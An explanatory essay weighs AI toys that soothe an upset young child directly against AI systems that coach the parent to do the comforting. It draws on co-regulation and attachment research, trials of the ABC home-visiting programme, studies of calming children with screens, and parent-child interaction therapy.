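# AI that coaches parents to calm a distressed child, instead of soothing the child itself

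## Two designs for an AI that responds to an upset child

An AI system can respond to an upset young child in two ways. A child-facing soother is a toy, robot or app that talks to the child, sings or offers a distraction. A parent-facing coach sends advice and prompts to the parent, who does the comforting. Parent coaching is older than this software. In parent-child interaction therapy (PCIT), a treatment for young children's behaviour problems, a therapist coaches a parent live while the parent plays with the child. Most of the children concerned are under eight, an age at which they still rely heavily on adults to calm down.

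Suppose a four-year-old boy loses a board game to his sister, sweeps the pieces off the table and screams. His father is at the stove with a pan of hot oil.

Suppose first that a talking soft toy sits on the table. Its microphone picks up the scream and any words in it, and the software guesses that the child is unhappy. The toy then tells a joke, plays a song or proposes another game. An app on a tablet would do much the same with a cartoon. The device does all the soothing while the father goes on cooking. If the boy is quiet by the time dinner is ready, the device has succeeded by the obvious measure.

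Toys that can hold this kind of conversation are already on sale, though companies market them as friends or learning companions, not as a way to calm tantrums. One is Gabbo, a soft toy from Curio Interactive. The University of Cambridge's *Report calls for AI toy safety standards to protect young children* describes a three-year-old who told Gabbo "I'm sad". The toy misheard, and answered that it was a happy little bot and that the fun should go on. Emily Goodacre, one of the researchers, worries that such a child may get comfort from neither the toy nor an adult. In the kitchen, the lack of comfort from an adult seems the larger worry, because the father has heard a cheerful voice from the table and has no particular reason to look up.

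In the second design, the software coaches the father. It responds when a phone on the counter picks up the same scream, a sensor on the boy's wrist registers a racing pulse, or the father asks for help. On a screen or through an earpiece, it advises him to take the pan off the heat, get down to the boy's height, and tell him he can see he is cross about losing. The boy hears nothing from the software. Success is harder to define in this design. A quiet boy at dinner is part of it, but the coach is meant to help the father respond better than he would have alone, and to leave the boy needing less help over the months to cope with losing a game.

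In *PACEE*, Mei, Fu and colleagues (2025) built a coach of this general kind for parents of children aged three to six. In one of its preset situations, "Not First", a child is angry or disappointed at not winning, much as in the board game example. The parent picks the situation and the stage of the conversation. The software transcribes what parent and child say, estimates how far the conversation has progressed, and offers suggestions for that stage, with pictures of the scene and sentences for a parent who is stuck. Afterwards it reports on how the parent did. It also keeps a profile of how the child understands, expresses and regulates emotion, based on the recorded conversation and an interview with the parent.

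All of this suits a planned talk. A parent handling a pan of hot oil while a child screams won't choose a scenario from a menu. The father would more likely use PACEE after dinner, once the boy can bear to discuss what happened. The label "parent-facing coach" therefore covers both software used while the child is screaming and software used hours later, and sensing and timing are much harder for the first kind.

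### What a quiet child may mean

Self-regulation is a child's own ability to manage emotion, attention and behaviour. In co-regulation, a caregiver uses presence, voice, touch and words to help bring a child's distress down to a level the child can manage. *Co-Regulation From Birth Through Young Adulthood*, a practice brief from the Duke Center for Child and Family Policy, compares the two to filling one bucket. The child fills as much as he can and the adult fills the rest, with the adult's share shrinking as the child grows.

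The term "co-regulation" also has wider uses, which can be confusing. The Duke brief also uses it for the routines and surroundings that an adult arranges and for the teaching of skills, which at preschool age includes showing a child how to take a deep breath and prompting him to do it. *Coregulation*, a review of the biology and behaviour involved, applies the term more broadly, to the continuous adjustment of two partners to each other. That sense matters in the kitchen example because a screaming child upsets his father too.

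Responsiveness, which researchers also call sensitivity, means noticing a child's signals and responding to them promptly and appropriately. Responding appropriately is the difficult part. If the father declared the boy the winner, his response would be prompt and the noise would probably stop, but the boy would be no better at coping with losing.

Suppressing a child's distress means stopping its outward signs without dealing with the cause or teaching the child to manage it. Parents do this without technology. Wright, Cox and Giuliani (2025), in *Caregiver Assistance with Young Children's Emotion Regulation Strategies*, asked caregivers of children aged eighteen months to five years how they had responded to a child's emotion. One answer, which represented suppression, was that they had verbally encouraged the child to change the emotion, for example by saying "don't cry". Another, which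 represented acceptance, was that they had told the child it was OK to feel the emotion.

The boy might stop crying after ninety seconds in either of two ways. His father might turn off the stove, crouch, say that losing is rotten and hold him until his breathing slows. Or a cartoon might come on. If the boy usually cries for five minutes, both look like a large improvement when judged by time alone, but only the first is clearly co-regulation. *Child Distress Expression and Regulation Behaviors* (Gennis, Bucsea et al., 2022), a review of research on children under three, makes the general point that a fall in distress is not enough to show that a child has regulated an emotion, and that it is also necessary to look at what the child did and how that related to the distress.

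A quiet child is not always calm. Some children learn early that asking for support brings a negative response. *Attachment Classification, Emotion Regulation, and Defense Mechanisms* describes how these children show little reaction when a caregiver leaves, although they remain in a state of physiological arousal.

The cartoon can still be a reasonable choice. Wright and colleagues treat distraction as a separate strategy from suppression, and the Duke brief recommends redirecting a toddler's attention. The cartoon is part of co-regulation if it runs for two minutes while the father makes the pan safe and he then sits down and talks with the boy about the game, but it is suppression if the matter ends there. Most of the evidence for telling which it was comes later, from whether the screaming starts again when the cartoon stops, whether the boy can say what upset him, and how much help he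 needs the next time he loses.

Crying also helps children get care. Gennis and colleagues describe crying in the first months of life as a reflex that draws the caregiver close. *Understanding emotion dysregulation from infancy to toddlerhood with a multilevel perspective* raises the possibility that showing distress is a way for infants to regulate, since an infant who makes a need known is more likely to get the right attention. A four-year-old has other ways to call his father, but screaming still works well, and a device that quickly calms him may stop the screaming before anyone has come.

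Psychologists use the still-face paradigm, which Tronick and colleagues introduced in 1978, to study how infants react when a parent is present but unresponsive. The parent and infant sit about a metre apart for three episodes, usually of two minutes each. The parent first plays with the infant as they would at home, then keeps a neutral face and neither touches the infant nor responds, then plays again. *Autonomic nervous system functioning assessed during the Still-Face Paradigm* (Jones-Mason, Alkon and colleagues, 2018) reports that, on average, infants show less pleasure, look at the parent less and become more upset in the middle episode, and that some of the upset carries over into the third. In one study it cites, however, only about half of the infants showed the standard pattern. Researchers most often use the procedure at around six months, though a few have used it with children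 almost seven years old. *The role of maternal sensitivity, infant temperament, and emotional context* likens the infant's frustration to what happens in daily life when a parent cannot respond. This can happen when a parent is reading a phone, so researchers also use the procedure to study technoference, the interruption of parent-child interaction by the parent's use of a device.

### The designs in between

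Few systems follow only one of these two designs. Mei and colleagues sort earlier work by whether the AI teaches the child directly, supports a parent who does the teaching, or shares the task with the parent. For an upset child, it helps to also ask who is with the child at the end, which gives four designs.

| Design | What the child gets from the machine | In the kitchen |
|---|---|---|
| Parent-only coach | Nothing | The father gets a prompt and goes to the boy |
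| AI in a three-way conversation | Speech or movement, with the parent taking part | A robot on the table talks to both and suggests that they breathe together |
| Child-facing tool that hands over to the parent | A little company, then silence | A toy occupies the boy while the father turns off the stove, then calls the father over and stops |
| Child-facing tool alone | All the comfort on offer | A toy talks until the boy is quiet, and the father cooks |

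PACEE fits in the first row, though not perfectly. It makes pictures for the conversation and supplies sentences that the parent can pass on, so some of what reaches the child comes from the AI.

*Towards Emotion Co-regulation with LLM-powered Socially Assistive Robots* (Li, Schijve and colleagues, 2025) describes a three-way design. The robot, MiRo-E, looks like a small animal, with ears that turn and a tail that wags. A large language model (the sort of AI that runs chatbots) writes what it says. It sits between a parent and a child who are assembling LEGO under a time limit. A researcher watches and can trigger its routines remotely, so a person does part of the sensing that would matter most at home. If parent and child argue, the robot leads both in deep breathing, moving its head in time with a light on its back. After a routine, the language model switches off and the robot acts as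 if it were falling asleep.

One routine comes close to handing the child back to the parent. When either the parent or the child uses physical force to control the other, the robot first tells the parent what touch can do for a child and urges the parent to comfort the child with a gentle touch. But it then droops, acts sad and invites the child to cheer it up by stroking its back, which gives the child something to touch besides the parent. The two children in the pilot were both ten, one with ADHD and one with autism, so the setting is quite different from that of a four-year-old and a board game.

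In theory, the hand-over design fits the kitchen scenario best, because the parent cannot leave the oil and a screaming boy should not have to wait long. But it has the awkward requirement that the toy be interesting enough to hold an angry four-year-old's attention and then stop while he still wants it to continue.

### Five links between a prompt and a child

A child-facing soother needs only a couple of things to go right. It must detect the distress, and what it does next must quiet the child. The coach's route to the child is longer, and anyone who claims that it helps children is making five claims:

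1. The prompt arrives at a useful moment.
2. The parent acts on it.
3. The parent's response to the child improves.
4. The child benefits.
5. The parent keeps the skill.

Human coaching programmes rest on much the same reasoning. In Attachment and Biobehavioral Catch-up (ABC), a coach visits a family at home for ten sessions and comments on the parent's responses as they happen. *Adapting an Evidence-Based Home Visiting Intervention for Mothers With Opioid Dependence* (Labella, Eiden and colleagues, 2021) explains that these comments change how the parent behaves, which in turn supports the child's attachment and self-regulation.

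Any of these steps can fail. The system may mistake a shriek of delight for a tantrum, or prompt the father after he has already shouted. He may have both hands full, or not want advice from a phone. If he does act on the prompt, he may say the suggested sentence through clenched teeth, following the prompt without responding any better. The Duke brief tells caregivers to attend first to their own feelings and reactions, and *The Relational Cascade Model*, a framework for testing caregiver coaching, holds that a caregiver who is not calm cannot co-regulate at all. If that is right, the most useful first prompt might be about the father's own breathing, not the boy. Even if the father does everything well, a boy who is hungry and up past his bedtime may keep screaming.

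Losses along such a chain compound. Suppose, for illustration, that each of the first four links holds four times in five when the one before it has held. The boy then benefits from the coach in about 41 per cent of episodes (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8). Evidence that one link holds also doesn't show that the next one does. Mei and colleagues are careful not to claim that PACEE makes parents better at coaching emotions, which experts would have to assess.

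Soothing the child directly takes fewer steps than coaching a parent to do it, but that is an advantage only if the goal is to quiet the child. A company's claim that its toy teaches a child to cope with losing requires more steps, because the child must learn something from the toy and use it when the toy isn't there.

The fifth link concerns the father and runs over months. A coach can do well on the other four and still fail at this one. If the father always waits for the phone to buzz before he crouches down, the boy has had some better evenings, but his father has not learned to manage one alone. Coaches usually address this by fading, which means gradually reducing the prompts as the parent starts to use the skill without them. To do this, software has to track what the father does unprompted.

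## What a child gains from being calmed by a caregiver rather than a device

Coaching a parent to calm a child takes more steps than having a device soothe the child directly, so it is worthwhile only if comfort from a parent gives the child something that comfort from a device does not. Developmental psychologists generally think it does, because a child who repeatedly calms down with an adult's help gradually learns to calm down partly alone. Randomised trials support the claim that better caregiving improves children's later self-regulation, at least in families at high risk. The evidence that calming devices hinder children's development is much weaker.

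### How comfort becomes a skill

When the boy in the kitchen loses his board game, his heart races, his muscles tense and he can think of nothing but the game. His father comforts him until his body settles, which the boy could not yet do alone. Labella and colleagues describe infants as relying on their parents to co-regulate their physiology, emotions and behaviour, and a furious four-year-old still depends on his father in much the same way.

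A child learns little from being calmed by a caregiver once, but after many times he comes to expect that help will arrive and that it will work. Attachment researchers, who study how children turn to particular adults for safety and comfort, call this kind of expectation a secure-base script. Opie, Waters and colleagues (2026) describe the script in *Practitioner Review*, a survey of the field by 47 specialists. An adult and child are getting on well, then something goes wrong and the child shows that he needs help. The adult gives physical and emotional support that resolves the problem, and the two go back to what they were doing. A child who knows this sequence from experience has a reason to bear being upset a little longer, since he expects the feeling to end.

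The child also learns ways to calm down. Children start with reflexes, such as turning the head away. By preschool age, according to *Parental technoference and preschoolers' emotional and behavioral problems*, they deliberately shift their attention away from what upsets them, or use play to cope. They learn much of this from adults. A father who tells his son "you're cross because you wanted to win" gives him words he can one day use instead of sweeping everything off the table.

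To use the sentence, the boy must hold back his first impulse. Psychologists call the ability to do this effortful control. *Cure for tantrums?* (Konok, Binet and colleagues, 2024) defines it as the ability to inhibit a dominant response in favour of a weaker one. The researchers write that it has a basis in temperament, but that the child's surroundings, especially early relationships with parents, also contribute considerably to its development.

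Opie and colleagues report that children whose caregivers respond consistently tend to become more independent later and better at regulating themselves. They stress that this holds for groups, with many individual exceptions, and that links between a child's attachment and later outcomes are small to moderate. The caregiver does not have to be the mother. Most children have several attachment relationships, including with fathers, grandparents and childcare workers, and current evidence does not show that the one with the mother matters more for development than the one with the father.

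A cartoon can also lower the boy's arousal, perhaps faster than his father can. But it doesn't give him words for what happened or help him rejoin the game, and he may learn to expect a screen to end the feeling. Konok and colleagues worry that a child who gets used to this will be slower to develop his own ways of calming down, and that taking the device away will set off new tantrums.

Parents and tablets both calm a child from the outside, but a parent changes what he does as the child grows. This is the best explanation of why relying on a tablet might get in the way of self-regulation when relying on a parent doesn't. A father rocks a baby, prompts a four-year-old to take a breath and expects an eight-year-old to leave the table for a minute alone, while a cartoon offers the same thing at every age. Some devices could adapt too. Software that named the child's feeling, suggested a breath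 and did slightly less each month would follow much of the same sequence. It still couldn't hold the child, and it wouldn't be the person the child turns to about everything else. Attachment theory gives that relationship a central place, which implies that even a very good soothing toy couldn't fully replace being calmed by a parent.

### Out of step and back again

None of this requires a parent to soothe perfectly. Ed Tronick, who introduced the still-face experiment and co-wrote *Practitioner Review*, is also known for a theory of mismatch and repair. He and his colleagues studied mothers playing with their infants moment by moment and found that ordinary pairs were out of step much of the time. The infant looked away while the mother was trying to get a smile, or wanted quiet when she wanted a game. Usually the mismatch was brief, and the mother or the infant corrected it.

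Tronick argued that infants learn from the repair of mismatches with their caregivers. During a short mismatch, an infant is mildly uncomfortable and tries something, such as looking away, sucking a thumb or making a noise to bring the mother back. When the discomfort then ends, the infant has some evidence that bad moments pass and that its own efforts help to end them. An infant whose parent prevented every mismatch would have no chance to learn this. If mismatches drag on without repair, the infant gets evidence of the opposite.

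The same idea applies, more loosely, to the kitchen. Suppose the father shouts at the boy to pick up the pieces, hears himself, moves the pan off the heat and comes over to apologise for shouting. He has responded badly to his son and then reconnected with him. An established parenting programme, Video-feedback Intervention to promote Positive Parenting and Sensitive Discipline (VIPP-SD), teaches something similar. According to Opie and colleagues, it presents a pause as sometimes necessary to calm a conflict, followed by a repair of the interaction.

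The theory is a reason not to judge any system by how fast it quiets a child. A toy that starts singing at the first whimper takes away time in which the boy might have tried to calm himself. A coach that alerted the father at every whimper would have him step in just as early, so coaching the parent has no automatic advantage here. The theory doesn't specify how long a delay is useful, or at what age. Tronick observed infants at play, so applying his observations to a four-year-old in a rage takes some extrapolation.

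### What happens to children when parents change

Parents who respond sensitively tend to have children who regulate their emotions well, but this correlation alone is weak evidence that the sensitivity is the cause. Parents and children share genes, homes and money troubles, and an easy child makes it easier to be a sensitive parent. A randomised trial of a parenting programme avoids these problems because chance decides which parents receive the programme. If their children later do better than the other children in the trial, the programme is the likely cause.

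Researchers have run several such trials of ABC, the ten-session home programme. It asks parents to comfort the child during distress, follow the child's lead with delight at other times, and avoid frightening behaviour. The comparison group usually gets Developmental Education for Families, which also has ten home visits but covers children's thinking and language instead of parents' sensitivity. The extra attention of a weekly visitor therefore cannot explain a difference between the groups.

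*Enhancing Attachment Organization Among Maltreated Children* (Bernard et al., 2012) tested ABC's effect on attachment. The 120 children came from families that a large American city was trying to keep out of foster care. The most common reasons for the city's involvement were domestic violence, drug use, homelessness and neglect. The children averaged about ten months old when they joined. The researchers randomly assigned sixty to each programme and later watched them in the Strange Situation, a laboratory procedure of about twenty minutes in which the parent leaves the child and returns twice.

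In that procedure, researchers look at how the child uses the returning parent for comfort. A secure child goes to the parent and calms down. Other children turn away, or seek contact but cannot be soothed. Children classed as disorganised freeze, act in contradictory ways or seem afraid of the parent. In the ABC group 32 per cent were disorganised, against 57 per cent in the comparison group, a medium effect (d = 0.52, about half a standard deviation). That is about one fewer disorganised child for every four families who got ABC instead of the other programme. ABC also raised the share of secure children, to 52 per cent against 33 per cent in the comparison group (d = 0.38).

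The result for disorganisation is more robust than the result for security. Researchers normally use the Strange Situation only with children up to about two years old, and some children in the trial were older. When Bernard and colleagues excluded those children, the difference in disorganisation remained (d = 0.47), but the difference in security shrank to d = 0.28 and was no longer statistically significant.

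Working through the parent does not guarantee such results. An earlier meta-analysis cited by Bernard and colleagues pooled fifteen programmes meant to prevent disorganised attachment and found almost no overall effect (d = 0.05). In one trial of a much longer programme, which began before birth and had about thirty sessions, 41 per cent of the children who received it had disorganised attachment, against 19 per cent of those who did not. Programmes that focused on changing parents' sensitivity did better than those that also worked on parents' childhood memories or social support.

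#### Stress hormones and self-control

To see whether attachment affects children beyond the relationship itself, researchers have measured cortisol, a hormone the body releases under stress. In most people, cortisol is high on waking and falls through the day, but it often falls less in children who have lived with neglect. A healthy result is therefore a steeper daily fall, not just less cortisol.

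*Intervention effects on diurnal cortisol rhythms of Child Protective Services-referred infants* reports on 115 children a little over four years old, about three years after ABC or the comparison programme. The ABC children started the day with more cortisol and had a steeper decline by bedtime (β = −0.19, p = .02; β measures the strength of a relation, with 0 meaning none), when levels were about the same in both groups. The researchers had seen a similar pattern three months after the visits ended, so the difference had lasted through much of early childhood.

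Several trials looked at behaviour closer to that in the board game. In *Intervention effects on negative affect of CPS-referred children*, 56 children whose parents had received ABC showed less negative emotion during a challenging task than 61 children in the comparison group. *Promoting Compliance in Children Referred to Child Protective Services* (2020) reports that, among 101 children, those in the ABC group were significantly better at following instructions when they were about three, roughly two years after most of the visits.

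A version of ABC for toddlers directly targets co-regulation. Its coaches help parents stay calm when a toddler is overwhelmed, accept the child's feelings and notice how their own past affects their reactions, according to *Attachment-Based Parenting Interventions and Evidence of Changes in Toddler Attachment Patterns*. Kirby, Biggs and colleagues (2024) describe a trial of this version in *Interventions for pre-school children in foster care*. At about age four, foster children in the trial had fewer attention problems and switched more flexibly between rules than the comparison group. Kirby and colleagues rate the evidence that ABC helps foster children's development as particularly good, but call the findings on attachment and other relationship outcomes mixed. An early foster-care trial found no difference in problem behaviour a month after the visits.

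*Effectiveness of Attachment-Based Interventions for Maltreated Children's Well-Being*, a 2026 review, includes much longer-term results for one group of families involved with child protection services. Their children received ABC or the comparison programme as infants, and researchers tested them again in middle childhood.

| Average age | What researchers measured | ABC group against the comparison group |
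|---|---|---|
| 8 | Inhibitory control (holding back a response) | Better |
| 8½ | Brain activity, by EEG | More of the fast activity typical of low-risk children |
| 8½ | Daily fall in cortisol | No significant difference |
| 9½ | Heart rate while recounting a stressful event with the caregiver | Lower |
| 10 | Behaviour problems | No significant difference |
| 10½ | Inhibitory control | No significant difference |

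Ten visits in infancy are a small dose, so it would be surprising if every effect lasted to age ten. Some did, but the cortisol difference found at age four had disappeared by eight and a half, and the advantage in inhibitory control faded between age eight and age ten and a half. The long-term evidence also comes from fewer families than the number of papers suggests. The review covers fifteen papers on ABC from five groups of families, and eight of the papers are about this one group. In most of the reviewed trials, the analysis left out some families originally assigned to a programme, so dropouts may have biased some results.

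#### Does the parent's sensitivity carry the effect?

If caregiving is what helps, children should gain most where their parents changed most. *Parental sensitivity mediates the sustained effect of Attachment and Biobehavioral Catch-up* tests this with 103 of the children when they were about eight and a half years old. Parents who had received ABC were more sensitive soon afterwards (β = 0.28), and children of more sensitive parents had a steeper daily fall in cortisol years later (β = −0.53). The indirect effect of ABC through sensitivity, which is the product of these two figures, was −0.15 and statistically significant (p = .038).

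The 2026 review records no overall effect on cortisol at this same follow-up, but both results can be right. A trial of this size may be able to detect a strong path through sensitivity but not the total difference between the groups, which also reflects everything else that happened to these children in eight years. Still, parents have less reason to be impressed by the path if the programme shows no average benefit for children.

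*Promoting Compliance in Children Referred to Child Protective Services* also found that parents' sensitivity, measured a month after the visits, partly mediated the improvement in children's compliance at age three. Opie and colleagues report that across 25 randomised trials of VIPP-SD, larger gains in sensitivity went with larger gains in secure attachment. Bernard and colleagues did not test mediation in their attachment trial but suggested it for future research.

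Mediation is weaker evidence than the trials themselves. The trials assigned parents to ABC at random, but the parents who became more sensitive were not randomly selected and may have differed in other ways, such as being less depressed. *Effects of an Early Home Visiting Program on Maternal Depression* (McLaughlin, Fasano and Dozier, 2025) found that 163 mothers reported fewer symptoms of depression after ABC than before, and it cites a randomised trial with the same result. A mother whose mood lifts might become more sensitive and also make home calmer in ways that measures of sensitivity miss.

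These trials also differ from the case of the father in the kitchen. ABC changes how parents play with their children, whether they frighten them, and how they comfort them, and the trials do not separate the effects of the three. A boy might gain more from his parents' delight in an ordinary game than from their response when he loses one. The families in the trials had also come to the attention of child protection services or were fostering, so many of the children had more to gain than a child whose parents already respond well most of the time. Even so, the trials are good evidence that changing caregiving changes children, but they are not evidence against soothing devices, because nobody in them received one.

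### When a parent hands over a screen

Parents often use screens to calm children. Konok and colleagues cite a survey in which 65 per cent of parents used mobile devices to keep a child calm in public. A small number of studies have examined what happens when this becomes a habit.

Radesky and colleagues followed 422 parents and their children aged three to five for six months in a study published in *JAMA Pediatrics*. At the start, children whose parents more often used a mobile device to calm them had weaker executive functioning, the skills of holding a plan in mind and resisting impulses, and reacted more emotionally. Over time, only emotional reactivity remained linked to device use. Children who were calmed with devices more often tended to be more reactive later, and more reactive children tended to be calmed with devices more often later. *Problematic Digital Technology Use Measures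 in Children Aged 0 to 6 Years*, a review, notes that this pattern appeared specifically in boys and in children high in surgency, a temperament marked by high activity, impulsiveness and eagerness.

In Michigan Medicine's *Frequently using digital devices to soothe young children may backfire*, Radesky argues that a device distracts a child from a feeling without teaching a skill, and that children who don't learn these skills early are more likely to struggle under stress at school. Her study's findings are consistent with that explanation, but the study did not test it. It also measured device use with a single question and followed the families only briefly, according to 2 Minute Medicine's *Use of mobile devices for calming associated with increased emotional reactivity*.

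Konok and colleagues surveyed the parents of 265 children in Nova Scotia, Canada, in 2020, when the children were about three and a half, and again in 2021. They asked how often the statement "I let my child use media to calm them down when they are ..." was true. In the first year, 38 per cent of parents did this regularly or frequently. A year later, their children scored about 0.3 points higher for anger on a seven-point scale than the other children (β = 0.128, p = .013), which is roughly a quarter of the usual spread between children. This analysis allowed for the child's earlier anger, total screen time, parental stress, income and several other factors. These children also had lower effortful control, but their impulsiveness was not affected.

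#### Which came first?

Reverse causation is the main difficulty with these studies. If one child cries for two minutes when a tower of blocks falls over and another cries for twenty, the second child's parents will try more ways to calm the child, and eventually one of them will be a tablet. If the second child is still the angrier of the two a year later, a survey would link tablet use with anger even if the tablet had no effect.

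Both research teams tried to deal with this by measuring each child at least twice and testing whether device use predicts later anger after accounting for earlier anger. Konok and colleagues also tested the reverse path, from earlier anger to later device use. They present this path as a finding in their abstract, but the result falls short of the usual threshold for statistical significance (β = 0.159, p = .094). The estimate is too uncertain to confirm or rule out the reverse path, though other studies they review find that parents more often give devices to children with difficult temperaments.

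Controlling for earlier anger helps only to the extent that the researchers measured it well. A parent's answers to six questions measure a child's temper only roughly, and whatever the questions miss can still lead to both tablet use and later tantrums. The same parent reported the child's anger and the device use, so a parent having a bad year might overstate both. Total screen time predicted later anger about as strongly as calming with devices did (β = 0.133), which makes it harder to attribute the effect to soothing in particular.

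The first round of the Canadian study also took place during a lockdown, when parents had few alternatives to a screen. The review of problematic technology use describes a study by Gueron-Sela and colleagues that found no link between using devices to regulate emotion during lockdown and children's behaviour problems afterwards. An earlier long-term study, discussed by Konok and colleagues, found that calming children with devices was associated with rising negative emotion only in those who had shown little of it to begin with. That doesn't fit easily with the simple view that devices mainly harm children who are already difficult.

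Researchers have also tended to treat all screens alike. Kwon, Armstrong and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Sectional Associations of Screen Media Use Patterns with Executive Functioning*, argue that a single total for screen time may hide differences between watching videos and playing games, and between a tablet and a television. Their study of 238 mothers and their three- and four-year-olds measured everything at one time, so it cannot show whether patterns of screen use or differences in executive functioning came first.

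Together, the studies give parents a reason not to make a tablet their usual way of calming a crying child. They don't show that ten minutes of cartoons in a crowded waiting room does any harm. They test ordinary phones, tablets and televisions, and a toy built to help a child calm down could work quite differently.

### What a soothing toy might do better

Purrble is a plush animal with a simulated heartbeat. The heart beats fast when an upset child picks it up, then slows as the child strokes it, until the toy purrs. Unlike a cartoon, which a child only watches, Purrble gives the child something slow and repetitive to do with the hands, and a reason to do it, because the animal seems to need calming. The child is practising something close to what a parent does, and may notice his own breathing slow with the heartbeat.

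A child who calms down with Purrble may not be able to calm himself without it. A fair test would give some families Purrble and others an ordinary soft toy or nothing, then take Purrble away after some months and see how the children cope with losing a game. A child's liking for Purrble, or a parent's impression that bedtime is easier, would not show whether the child can calm himself without it, although an easier bedtime has some value.

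Therapeutic robots can go further, because they can move, speak and lead exercises. MiRo-E, an animal-like robot, leads a breathing routine, for example. A robot can demonstrate slow breathing the same way every evening, whereas most parents can't promise always to be patient. However, MiRo-E's pilot included only two ten-year-olds, and it showed that such a routine is possible but not that it teaches anything lasting.

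Unlike a cartoon, a conversational toy can in principle give the child words for the feeling, but it must first interpret the child's words correctly. The three-year-old who told Gabbo "I'm sad" got a cheerful answer because the toy misheard, and a young child will find it hard to correct such a mistake. The mistake resembles one of Tronick's mismatches, except that the toy did not detect it and so could not repair it. Better speech recognition would help, but it would not bring an adult to the child.

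There is decent evidence that children can learn regulation from someone other than a parent, which counts in favour of soothing the child directly. Kirby and colleagues include trials of Kids in Transition to School, a programme for foster children of about five. The children attended 24 two-hour group sessions without their caregivers, who had fewer meetings of their own. Among 192 children, those in the programme developed better self-regulation and were less oppositional and aggressive in class than those who received the usual services. But people ran the groups and caregivers also took part, so the result does not carry over directly to a toy.

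The importance of a caregiver's physical presence is less clear-cut than attachment theory might suggest. *The Development of Stress Reactivity and Regulation in Children and Adolescents* describes an experiment by Seltzer and colleagues in which girls aged seven to twelve took a standard stress test. Afterward, cortisol returned to normal quickly in girls whose mothers were beside them and at the usual, slower rate in girls who had only the experimenter there. Girls who spoke to their mothers by telephone fell in between. A voice from a device can therefore comfort a child, at least an older one, when it belongs to someone the child already relies on. A toy that said "your dad is on his way, he's just making the pan safe" and then put the father's voice through would provide some of the same comfort, as long as the father did come.

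### Testing the two designs against each other

None of the trials and surveys above compares a device that soothes the child with a coach for the parent and then measures the child's self-regulation. The ABC trials compare one way of helping parents with another. The screen studies compare children whose parents use devices more or less often, without random assignment. Because the children, outcomes and alternatives all differ, the medium-sized effect of ABC on attachment can't be compared with the small association between tablets and anger to show that coaching works better than soothing.

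A proper comparison would randomly give similar families a soothing toy, a coach for the parent, or neither. For several months the toy would probably look better, since it acts at once and the parents are still learning. The researchers would then have to remove both the toy and the coach. Some weeks later, each child would face a real disappointment, once with a parent in the room and once without. Observers who did not know the family's group would record how long the distress lasted, what the child did about it, and whether the child asked anyone for help. The coach's benefits would be harder to show without a parent in the room, because the coach would have helped the child only through the parent.

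## How live coaching changes what parents do

PCIT, which began in the 1970s, is the closest human model for software that prompts a parent during an interaction. Researchers have measured how much PCIT helps families, and some have analyzed recordings remark by remark to find out which kinds of coaching make it effective.

### Inside a PCIT session

Parent–child interaction therapy (PCIT) is for children aged about two to seven with serious behaviour problems, such as constant defiance or aggression. The parent and child usually play in a clinic room while the therapist watches from another room, often through a one-way mirror, and talks to the parent through an earpiece. Therapists can also coach over a video link, or from a short distance away in the family's home. In the clinic, the child hears only the parent. Liao, Ruggiero and colleagues (2026) explain in *Effects of parent–child interaction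 therapy dosage on child and parent outcomes* that this lets children see their parents as the source of the change. The same argument applies to an AI that coaches parents.

Before coaching starts, the therapist listens for five minutes and tallies what the parent says by category, such as praise, question or command, using the Dyadic Parent-Child Interaction Coding System (DPICS). The tally shows what the parent needs to work on. Scherpbier, Abrahamse and colleagues (2025), in *Therapist Coaching in Parent-Child Interaction Therapy in the Netherlands*, point out that a parent who uses few of the skills in those five minutes will probably use few afterwards, so the therapist will have little to praise during coaching. Coaching then takes about thirty minutes, roughly two-thirds of most sessions, according to Gese's (2021) undergraduate thesis on two American trials, *The Relation of Therapist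 Behaviors to Treatment Engagement and Outcomes in PCIT*. Parents practise the skills at home between sessions.

In the first phase, child-directed interaction, the child leads the game and the parent follows. Therapists teach five skills under the acronym PRIDE: praise, reflect, imitate, describe and enjoy. Praise should be labelled, meaning it names what the child did well, as in "thank you for waiting" rather than "good boy". Reflecting means repeating or building on the child's words, and describing means saying aloud what the child is doing. Parents also learn to avoid criticism, as well as questions and commands, which take control of the game away from the child even when kindly meant.

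Suppose the father from the kitchen takes his son to PCIT, and the two are building with blocks. Part of an early session might go like this:

| What the boy does | What his father says | Code | What the coach says next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picks up a red block | "What are you making?" | Question (avoid) | "That was a question." |
| Puts it on the tower | "You're putting the red one on top." | Behaviour description | "Great description!" |
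| Says it's a castle | "It's a castle with a red roof." | Reflection | "Nice reflecting." |
| Reaches for a wheel | "Put a blue one there." | Direct command (avoid) | "Let him choose." |
| Knocks the tower over and starts again | "Good boy." | Unlabelled praise | "Tell him what was good." |
| Steadies the bottom block | "I like how you kept trying." | Labelled praise | "Lovely labelled praise!" |
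| Puts the door on the roof | "Doors don't go there." | Criticism (avoid) | "Describe his door instead." |

To finish this phase, the father must produce ten labelled praises, ten behaviour descriptions and ten reflections in five minutes of play, with fewer than three questions, commands or criticisms. *Examining English- and Spanish-Speaking Therapist Behaviors in Parent–Child Interaction Therapy* (Green Rosas, McCabe and colleagues, 2022) gives this as the standard for mastery. That is one skill every ten seconds, a rate that would be unnatural in everyday conversation. The standard is presumably so high because a father who can meet it on demand will still use some of the skills when he is tired or cross. Families in the trials that Gese analysed averaged about eight sessions in this phase.

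In the second phase, parent-directed interaction, parents learn to give clear commands and to follow a fixed time-out routine when the child doesn't comply. Liao and colleagues explain that the routine is meant to let the parent's own emotional reaction subside while giving the child predictable consequences. Families graduate when the parent has mastered both phases, feels able to handle the child, and rates the child's behaviour at 114 or lower on the Eyberg Child Behavior Inventory (ECBI). The ECBI has 36 items and a maximum score of 252, and a score of 131 or more indicates a clinical problem.

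Parents therefore do much of their practice while the child is content. After the first phase, the father would have practiced noticing and describing what his son does, but not while the boy was screaming. The second phase is more like the situation in the kitchen, because a child who has just heard an unwelcome command may well get upset while the therapist is still listening.

### How much PCIT helps, and how many families finish

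*Parent-child interaction therapy* (Thomas, Abell and colleagues, 2017) pooled 23 studies with 1,144 participants. Parent-child interaction therapy (PCIT) reduced externalising behaviour, such as defiance and aggression, by 0.87 standard deviations compared with control groups (95% confidence interval 0.58 to 1.17), which is a large effect. If scores follow a bell curve, the average child who had PCIT behaved better afterwards than about four in five children in the control groups. Parents reported less stress, and researchers observed children complying more with their parents' requests.

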